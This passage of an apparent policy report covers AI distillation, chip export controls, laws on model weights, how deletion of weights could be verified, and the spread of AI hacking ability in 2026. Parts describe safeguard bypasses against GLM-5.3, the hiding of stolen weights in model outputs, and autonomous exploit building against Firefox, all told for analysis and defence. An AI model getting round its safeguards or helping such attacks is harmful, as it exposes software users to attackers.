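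A better test would be a controlled experiment in which a developer trained the same base model twice, with and without American output, and compared the results. DeepSeek came close to the version without American output when it trained R1-Zero, which became far better at competition mathematics without worked solutions. This is good evidence that Chinese engineers could produce a large gain by themselves, but it doesn't rule out that the base model had already learned from American output during its main training. As for training with American output, Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can significantly improve reasoning, programming and tool use, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

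If distillation were the main cause, Chinese models should come closest to American ones in the skills that the distillers targeted and lag further in the rest. Kimi K3 did well on tests that Moonshot had picked and worse on hard research mathematics, which is consistent with this. But any developer would work hardest on the skills its customers pay for, whether or not it used distillation. Anthropic also found that gains in general reasoning carry over to subjects the exchanges barely touched, which may blur the difference between targeted skills and the rest.

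Smuggled and rented chips are another possible explanation for Chinese models' progress, besides distillation and clever engineering. In February 2026 a senior US official said the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. According to Just Security, Chinese developers also used American chips through cloud companies in other countries and carried training data to computing clusters in Southeast Asia. The more unrecorded chips they used, the less of their progress is left to attribute to distillation. An accurate count of the chips behind each major Chinese model would probably settle more of the dispute than another count of exchanges with American models.

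The most direct evidence would come from blocking distillation of American models without changing the supply of chips, and something like this happened briefly in 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, describes a delay at Z.AI, which had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. These safeguards were in place before the latest chip rule took effect, so the delay suggests that access to American models mattered. But this is one anonymous account of one model, and "partly" could mean a little or a lot. Later delays will be harder to interpret because developers now face both restrictions at once.

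### Does distillation itself need advanced chips?

Anthropic argues that Chinese progress does not show that chip controls are useless. It says that extraction on this scale "requires access to advanced chips", and that the controls therefore restrain distillation as well as ordinary training. Whether that is right depends on the part of the distillation process.

The student's developer needs very little computing power to collect the answers, because the teacher runs on the American company's chips. Training on the answers takes more. The table estimates the computing power needed to train a model the size of Kimi K3, assuming that every exchange yields as much text as one of DeepSeek's training examples. For comparison, the first row shows pre-training on as many tokens as Moonshot used for the earlier K2. The last column uses the draft treaty's assumed speed for an H100.

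| Training run | Tokens | FLOP | Days on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 113 |
| One pass through 151 million exchanges | 809 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 |
| One pass through 23 million exchanges | 123 billion | 7.7 × 10^22 | 0.9 |

These are rough upper estimates, since no developer would keep every exchange. Even training a model of K3's size on every exchange in Moonshot's count would have taken less than a hundredth of the computation needed to pre-train it. A chip shortage severe enough to prevent this would also have prevented Moonshot from pre-training K3. Anthropic's argument is therefore weak when applied to fine-tuning on saved answers.

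Export controls have a much stronger effect on the rest of the process. Distillation still depends on a good base model, and pre-training one takes most of the chips. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing. Anthropic says that some distillers wanted tens of thousands of tasks for their own models to practice on; those models must attempt the tasks on their developers' chips. Serving the finished model to millions of customers takes still more chips. Reuters also notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing.

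Chip controls still restrain a developer who distills, mainly by limiting the base model it can train, the practice runs it can do and the number of users it can serve. Distillation partly offsets the controls by letting the developer get more out of whatever base model its chips can produce, which is valuable to a company already near the frontier. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, a policy institute that wants stronger measures, criticizes the White House for treating distillation and chips separately and calls for further policy on the link between them.

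### The November rule on remote computing

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, closed much of the gap that renting had left. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the export restrictions.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the main provision now requires a license when advanced chips in data centers supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt, but the chips they receive must be reported.

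Restricting the data center as well as the named buyer addresses a weakness of earlier measures. BIS put Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, on its list of restricted entities in January 2025, but Zhipu was still preparing a model with roughly 3 trillion weights in 2026. Other Chinese technology companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed, according to research that Just Security cites.

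Early reports suggest that the new rule is hurting Chinese AI companies. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that the company expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or longer if it loses overseas computing entirely. Z.AI had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. The Business Times reported that data centers in Asia were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, while the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent from its level at the end of October. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes an industry under pressure.

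Moonshot's forecast gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If a company releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average. If it releases one every year, the average age is six months. The rule would then add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, assuming each release was still as close to the frontier on its first day. The releases could also get worse, because a company with fewer chips has to train a smaller model or train it for less time.

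This worst-case forecast comes from unnamed people at a company with a reason to want the rule relaxed. Moonshot may get licenses, find Chinese chips or use its remaining computing power better. But the forecast is some of the clearest evidence that a limit on chips can still slow a company that has had plenty of answers from American models to learn from.

The rule does not affect the Kimi K3 file. An American company that hosts K3 for its own customers is not supplying computing power to Moonshot, so the main provision does not appear to cover the company.

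On November 23, with GLM-5.5 still unfinished, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion weights. If independent tests confirm this, Z.AI got much of what it had wanted from the larger model by improving one it already had.

### Cutting off the teacher

American companies can't take back the answers they have already sold, even if they stop selling new ones. Saved answers can be copied like a model's weights and are about as easy to store. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 151 million exchanges of the length assumed above would fill a little over 3 terabytes, about the size of two copies of Kimi K3. A developer can train each new base model on the same collection, or sell the collection. Anthropic says resellers already trade in saved exchanges with American models, so a company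 that never had an account may own some.

Losing access does set distillers back. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which it wouldn't have done if the answers it already had were good enough. Saved answers also can't grade the student's latest attempt or provide new tasks that target its current weaknesses. A developer who wants a strong model to do that needs live access to it.

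Some teacher models will always be available to query. Anyone with the hardware can use DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 to grade, explain and write tasks, and no American company can cut off that access. Both are weaker than the best closed models, so losing access to the closed models lowers the quality of teaching but doesn't end it.

A cutoff also has to cover every good teacher model, including older ones. Zhipu tried to learn hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu's staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. Anthropic and its competitor still hold the weights, so they can add protection or withdraw the models. Limiting access to selected users seems to work better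 still. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it restricts in this way.

Blocking only the exchanges about dangerous subjects would not be enough. In Anthropic's experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model could help someone gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either subject.

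How long a saved collection of answers stays useful depends on how fast the best models improve. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months continued for a year, the best models would handle tasks about ten times as long as the teachers that produced the answers could, and the collection would be a poor substitute for a current teacher. This is the situation under export controls, which hold back one country while the other keeps advancing. A worldwide halt to training would stop the best models from improving, so answers collected in the summer of 2026 would remain close to the best available for as long as the halt lasted.

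## Laws aimed at the weights themselves

A government can also regulate a finished model directly, by ordering whoever holds its weights to keep them in the country, delete them or take the model off the market. American and European authorities have tried all three since 2021. The rules have different purposes, but they all depend on the authorities knowing who has the weights.

### An export license for a file

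In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department added model weights to its list of items that need an export license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with chips, but it also created entry 4E091 for the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The count included fine-tuning and all other later training.

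Companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 partner countries and territories, such as Japan and Germany, could hold the weights in those places and most others without a license if they met security conditions. They could not send the weights to China or other places under a US arms embargo. The bureau would normally refuse a license to anyone else. The rule also applied to models trained abroad on chips subject to American export controls, so a Chinese developer using Nvidia chips might have needed an American license to export its own weights.

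The bureau was this strict because a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model, and further copying would be hard to prevent. It exempted models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, in effect leaving existing models alone and trying to control the next generation. The exempted models' weights were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so the bureau concluded that controlling them "would be ineffective".

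Published weights were exempt at any size. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. As a result, a developer with a large closed model needed a license to send the weights to one customer in India, but could publish them worldwide without one. OpenAI and Anthropic were unlikely to publish their best models just to avoid applying for a license. The control would have changed nothing for a company like Moonshot, which publishes its weights anyway.

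The rule also placed no new limits on using a model through an app or a programming interface. Foreign customers could still ask a closed model questions and save the answers, which is all distillation requires.

### How the rule counted open, fine-tuned and distilled models

The level at which control began could rise as open models improved. In simplified form, it was

controlled level = the larger of 10^26 and C

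C is the number of operations that a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best published model on a range of common benchmarks. If somebody published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models trained with fewer operations would no longer need a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. To give exporters certainty, the Bureau did not allow C to fall when training methods improved.

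The exemption worked less well than it sounds because it was based on operations, not ability. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on about as many tokens as its predecessor, it used roughly 10^25 operations, so C would still be far below 10^26. A closed model trained less efficiently in 2024 with 2 × 10^26 operations could be weaker than K3 and still need a license. The rule's introduction had said that closed models less powerful than the best open one would be exempt.

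The bureau did not want to discourage people from adapting open models, so it allowed a lot of extra training. A private model derived from published weights was controlled only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of C, whichever was higher. (The introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, apparently by mistake.) The 2.5 × 10^25 threshold is 250 times the post-training cap in the MIRI draft treaty, and a thousand H100s would need almost ten months to reach it at the speed the draft assumes.

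Large-scale distillation also counted. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished text from a single other model (the teacher), the developer had to add the operations used to generate that text. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train the teacher. The table applies these provisions to invented cases in which the original model and the closed teacher each took 2 × 10^26 operations to train.

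| Model | Operations counted | Subject to control? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed original | 2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The original after its developer publishes the weights | 2 × 10^26 | No |
| Private version of the published model, with 2 × 10^25 of extra training | 2.2 × 10^26 | No |
| Private version of the published model, with 6 × 10^25 of extra training | 2.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Closed student with 10^25 of its own training, 5 percent of it on the closed teacher's text | 10^25 | No |
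| The same student, with 20 percent on the closed teacher's text | slightly over 2.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

Adding the teacher's training was sensible, since it treats the student as a product of both runs, but the 10 percent test would have missed most of the distillation that matters. The developer of a model of K3's size, pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, could train it twice on all 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, at the length assumed earlier, and use only about 9 percent of the model's total operations. Aguirre's proposal avoids this gap by always adding the teacher's total, but a regulator would then have to find out where every developer's training text came from.

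The control on weights was never tested in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The announcement did not repeal the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. According to an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), the department formally repealed the rule only in late 2026. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule on remote computing brought back earlier license requirements for chips.

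### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has ordered companies to delete models. It bases these orders on how a company obtained its training data, not on what the model can do. Under this remedy, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement, a company that broke the law to get data must delete both the data and the models it built from that data.

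Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. In January 2021 the FTC alleged that Everalbum had switched on face recognition for most users without asking and had used millions of faces from their photos to develop the technology. The FTC also alleged that it had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under the settlement, Everalbum had 90 days to delete every model or algorithm it had developed even partly with biometric data from the app's users.

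In March 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The companies had offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their personal information without their parents' permission. They paid $1.5 million and had to delete the information and any models or algorithms built with it.

In December 2023, the FTC brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over harm to customers in its stores. Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent people. The FTC banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them.

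In each case the company certified the deletion itself, in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. None of the orders provided for an outside inspector to search the company's machines for leftover copies. A false statement could still be exposed, because the FTC can demand records and interview employees for years afterward, and a former engineer who knows about a hidden copy can report it. A company that sells photo storage or diet plans also has little reason to risk prosecution for an old model.

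The orders differed in how they treated outside parties. Rite Aid had to identify third parties that had received the images or the resulting models and tell them to delete their copies. The Everalbum and Kurbo orders bound the companies and people acting together with them, but did not make the companies retrieve anything from customers. That could have mattered for Everalbum, which also sold face recognition to businesses. Even Rite Aid's duty amounted to sending instructions, and an outside company that ignored them would not automatically have broken the FTC's order.

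Deletion also did not eliminate the underlying ability. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had introduced a new face recognition model in September 2020 that used no data from Ever's users. The FTC could accept that because it was punishing the misuse of people's photos. A government worried about the ability itself would also have to stop the company from training a replacement. An input limit could therefore complement a deletion order. Under the MIRI draft's ceiling, a company ordered to delete a model trained with 10^25 operations could not legally build another one like it.

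Under these precedents, the FTC has no grounds to order the deletion of a dangerous model that was trained on lawfully obtained data. Congress would have to pass a law making the danger itself grounds for deletion.

### The European power to recall a model

The European Union's AI Act has a provision much closer to an ordinary product recall. Under *Article 93*, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". General-purpose models, such as today's large language models, can do many different tasks. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses such a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

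The Commission can also ask for less drastic measures to reduce a risk, after an evaluation has raised serious concern about effects across the Union. It may begin with what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. According to a passage of the Act's introduction reproduced by Springlex (2024), providers also have procedural rights, which normally include at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In those two weeks, someone with a single gigabit connection could download Kimi K3 almost a hundred times. Authorities can move faster in an emergency.

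By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93. Predictions about how it would use the power, and how the courts would interpret it, therefore still have to be based on the legal text.

For a closed model, the meaning is fairly clear. The provider would block European customers or switch the model off, as it already can. The Act is much less clear about published weights. It defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use, but it has no separate definition for a model. If the Commission applied the same idea to K3, Moonshot might satisfy the law by closing its own pages and European service, because the definition requires only that a measure aim to take the system out of service, not that every downloaded copy stop working.

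The Commission would have trouble reaching the other holders through the same article, because it applies to providers. A European company that downloads K3 for its own staff does not become its provider. Someone who modifies a model can become its provider, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest this happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Distillation like DeepSeek's, applied to K3, would use less than a thousandth. Most people who fine-tune a recalled model would therefore not receive a request either.

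Passing the file on raises a similar problem. Under the Act's definition, given in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, making a model available on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the Union "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. That covers a company that gives weights away to attract customers, but probably not a hobbyist who shares them over BitTorrent. The Act also imposes no duties on people who use an AI system for purely personal purposes.

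European authorities could still hinder commercial use. National regulators can order a business to withdraw a product that contains a risky AI system, whatever model it uses. Large hosting sites have staff and customers in Europe and would probably remove a recalled model, as Hugging Face removed LLaMA's weights in 2023. These measures would limit the use of a model that only businesses could afford to run, but they would have little effect on a criminal group with its own servers.

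The Act also gives providers until August 2, 2027, to meet their duties for models they put on the European market before August 2, 2025, which include DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen2.5 models. Until then, a provider of one of these models could argue that it has not broken any duty that would justify a recall.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company's app disappeared from the Italian versions of Apple's and Google's stores. Anyone in Italy could still download R1's weights and run them. Doing so sent no personal data to DeepSeek, so the order had achieved its purpose. The order would have achieved very little if the authority had been worried about what R1 could do.

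### Why a rival would not believe the deletion

A sworn statement is useful to the FTC because American courts can punish the person who signs it if it is false. China's government would learn much less from an American company's sworn statement, and the American government would learn little from Moonshot's. If the two states agreed to destroy a dangerous model, each would want evidence that did not depend on the other's honesty.

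Inspectors could visit a data center, watch technicians overwrite the drives that held a model, and take the drives away to be shredded. They would then know that the model was gone from those drives, but not whether other drives held copies.

Training makes that list long. Developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they don't lose weeks of work if a chip breaks. When EleutherAI published its Pythia models for researchers in 2023, it included 154 checkpoints of each. A checkpoint from near the end of training is almost as good as the finished model, so all the late ones must be deleted too. Other copies may exist in backups, on a testing team's machines, or on the servers of a cloud company that hosts the service.

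Copying the weights also leaves the original file unchanged, so an inspector can't tell from the file whether someone has copied it. The computer may have logged the copying, but the owner controls the computer and can alter an ordinary log.

Searching for hidden copies works badly as well. Software can compute a short fingerprint of a file and look for the same fingerprint on other drives, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely. A holder could avoid a match by rounding the weights, fine-tuning the model slightly or encrypting the file. An encrypted model looks like any other encrypted data, which companies store for many innocent reasons.

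Barnett considers whether tamper-proof logs, kept from the beginning of training, would solve this. They would help, but someone might still extract the weights through a side channel, by reconstructing them from physical signs such as a chip's power consumption or radio emissions. Defenses against theft usually assume an outside attacker, but here the developer might be the one secretly making a copy, and it has the chips in its own building.

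Barnett calls verifiable deletion unsolved because a state can show that it destroyed the copies it declared, but not that it declared every copy.

### Partial solutions

Cryptographers have solved a narrower version of the problem. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, wanted to be certain that a small device, such as a sensor, had kept no malicious code. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory. The device must then return a short checksum that it can compute only if it has stored all of that data. Random data can't be compressed, so storing it means overwriting whatever was there before. If the device secretly keeps b bits of the old contents, it has to guess b bits of the new data, and its chance of guessing correctly is about

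1 ÷ 2^b

A device that holds back only 100 bits has less than a one in 10^30 chance of passing. A model's weights take up trillions of bits, so a device that passes has almost certainly erased them.

In principle, the method could be applied to a computing cluster. Inspectors would need about 17 minutes to fill the 1.28 terabytes of memory on sixteen H100s over a 10-gigabit line. Filling a thousand 20-terabyte drives would take 18 or 19 days, even over a 100-gigabit line. The inspectors would also have to know the true size of every memory and cut the equipment off from the outside so that it couldn't send the old data elsewhere during the test. The test would give them strong proof about the machines they inspected, but it wouldn't cover a drive that somebody had carried out a month earlier.

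If a developer stores a model's weights only in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, including copies nobody can find. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recognizes this method, called cryptographic erase, for clearing storage devices. But every copy of the key must be destroyed too, and the key may be only 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a slip of paper. The method would convince a rival only if a tamper-resistant chip had created the key and never released it, and if no chip had ever exposed the decrypted weights while running the model. Developers would have to build this in before training, so it can't help with today's models.

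Other researchers have tried to stop the weights from being stolen. An attacker who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers and collect them outside. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense in which a trusted computer repeats the model's work and checks whether the answers match what the model should have produced. Small differences between chips make perfect agreement impossible, so an attacker can still hide some information. On a model with 30 billion weights, the method slowed the theft by a factor of more than 200.

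Suppose a service sends out 1 megabyte a second. If every byte carried stolen weights, a file the size of K3 would leak in about 18 days. Slowing the leak by a factor of 200 would stretch that to nearly ten years. This protects only against theft through the data the service sends out, and only while somebody is checking that data. An employee could still carry the weights out on a drive, so a site would also need guards, searches and limits on who can touch the machines.

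A developer could combine these methods by training a model inside one sealed site, keeping the weights encrypted, checking everything that leaves, and letting inspectors watch from the first day. If the developer later deleted the weights, the inspectors might be fairly confident that no copy remained, because they would have seen every chance to make one. Nobody has demonstrated such a system against a determined state. It would also come too late for models that already exist, since their weights could have been copied before inspectors arrived.

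### One holder, few copies

Small numbers make a large difference even without perfect proof. Suppose each person or company with a copy has a 1 percent chance of secretly keeping it after an order to delete, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is then

0.99^n

where n is the number of holders. With one holder it is 99 percent, and with ten it is about 90. With a hundred it falls to 37 percent, and with a thousand it is less than one in 20,000. The 1 percent is invented, and real holders influence one another. But the result depends so heavily on n that better enforcement can't make up for a public release. To get back to 90 percent with a thousand holders, a government would need to bring each one's chance of cheating down to about one in 10,000.

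The FTC's cases were at the easy end of this range because the agency knew which company had built each model, the models had not spread to thousands of unknown people, and American courts could punish a company that disobeyed. The same conditions hold for a closed model whose developer has never let the weights leave its own servers. If a cloud company also holds a copy, a government can serve that company with the same order.

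A model shared among a limited group is harder to control. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop it from spreading further, but would have great difficulty verifying that no member had passed it on. A contract can help if it lists every copy and requires members to report where each one is stored. An American order also has no direct force over a member company in Singapore or Brazil unless that company does business in the United States or its own government cooperates.

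Stopping the use of a model is easier than proving that its weights were deleted, and for many purposes it is enough. If a court made a company switch off a closed model, its customers would lose access even if a hidden backup remained, though that backup would still worry a rival state.

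## Hacking ability in 2026, from a restricted model to public ones

A company that holds the only copies of a model can choose who uses it from the start, which is much easier than withdrawing it later. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off general sale because the model was so good at hacking. It gave the model to organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

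By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that came close to Mythos Preview on at least one test of how well models build cyberattacks.

### The head start

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the developer didn't intend to allow. An exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw, and a patch is a code change that removes the flaw. An attacker may need only one exploit, while defenders have to find the flaw, write the patch and install it on every affected machine.

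Project Glasswing began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model. In June it extended the program to about 150 more organizations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The model's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

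By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Repairing them was slower. Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often depends on volunteers, and published these counts:

| Stage reached by May 22, 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
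| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Maintainers had patched only one in seven, partly because many reports were recent and the usual deadline is 90 days. Some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they had no time to write patches.

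Companies with paid staff moved faster. Customers of a new Anthropic security product fixed over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, using the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 on their own code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

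### What Anthropic was holding back

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a hacking version of its capabilities index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some critics saw little difference between the two models. A few of the comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

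The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Glasswing paid for a huge amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms.

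Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in searching for flaws was probably that it produced fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious. If so, Anthropic's restriction mostly kept attackers from turning known flaws into working attacks. Defenders without access could still search their own code with models already on sale, so the restriction hurt them less than it might seem.

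### How soon public models followed

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and frontier models. The best open-weight model it tested was Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On long simulated attacks against whole networks, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The institute warned that defenders would have less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

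Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. During that time, Z.AI worked with vetted security partners. This was a small version of Glasswing, except that Z.AI had already set a date for releasing the model to everyone.

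In October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That gap is somewhat longer than the four months Epoch AI gives for models in general in early 2026. Counting back from August puts those closed models in January or February, before Mythos Preview. However, Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that on one test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance. The gap was therefore under five months for this skill, but Epoch AI's broader index suggests that GLM-5.3 had not yet matched Mythos Preview overall.

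The two models also differ in how easily someone can misuse them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but the nonprofit SaferAI found a similar contrast between slightly older models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

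Two more weeks of work on safeguards would have made GLM-5.3 harder to misuse through Z.AI's own service, but would have made much less difference to people with the weights.

### Six versions of Firefox

In the autumn, researchers at Epoch AI tested what an attacker with a modest budget could do with GLM-5.3. They used a delay in the way Mozilla delivers Firefox updates. Firefox is open source, so security fixes appear in its public code before users receive them. An attacker who can work out what flaw a fix repairs can exploit it until the update arrives. Security specialists call this window the patch gap, and taking advantage of it used to require skill and a lot of time.

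*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test that gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours on each version of Firefox. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German report on the study, adds that the model had a few simple tools and only the information that was public on the day that version was released. It worked without help after an initial instruction. To succeed, it had to produce a web page that could take a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

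GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions current between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computation, and the fastest took 12 hours. The whole project cost over $100,000 because the researchers also had to build a realistic offline copy of the environment and run preliminary experiments. Someone starting from nothing would probably pay more than $1,000 for a first attack, but later ones would be cheap.

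Ament and colleagues spent about another $100,000 trying to hack Google Chrome, without success. They don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since an attempt with better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. One candidate for a stronger model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights they expected to be released in early November.

No company hosting GLM-5.3, including Z.AI, blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but a criminal could claim the same. A rule requiring hosts to screen for hacking might stop some criminals, although they could then run the model on their own hardware.

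The six versions covered about 40 days, so each was current for a little under a week. An attacker who started on release day and needed the full 48 hours would have had four to five days left before the next version came out, and longer against people who update late. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster. They also reported to Mozilla a previously unknown flaw that the attacks on the most recent versions relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27.

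### The attacks that followed

An experiment on an offline copy of Firefox shows what attackers could do, but evidence of what they have done has to come from real incidents. On October 6, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert considered this a weakness in the case for banning open models. The lack of public attributions is weak evidence of safety, though, because an attacker who runs the model on their own machine leaves no customer account or request log for investigators to find.

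In early November, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Software companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

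Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using automated hacking programs, originally built for authorized security tests, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorized access to commercial models, so open models can't account for the whole rise. One of these programs was reportedly behind an October incident at the European Commission.

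The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited. AI let them search faster, more thoroughly, and at lower cost for weaknesses such as a forgotten password key or an unprotected connection. The agency said that ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The automated programs were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though future versions may be stealthier.

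This is encouraging for the attacks the NCSC saw in the autumn of 2026, but in the Firefox experiment, a user who had installed every available update would still have been vulnerable. Stopping that kind of attack depends on the software company changing how it publishes fixes, however careful users are.

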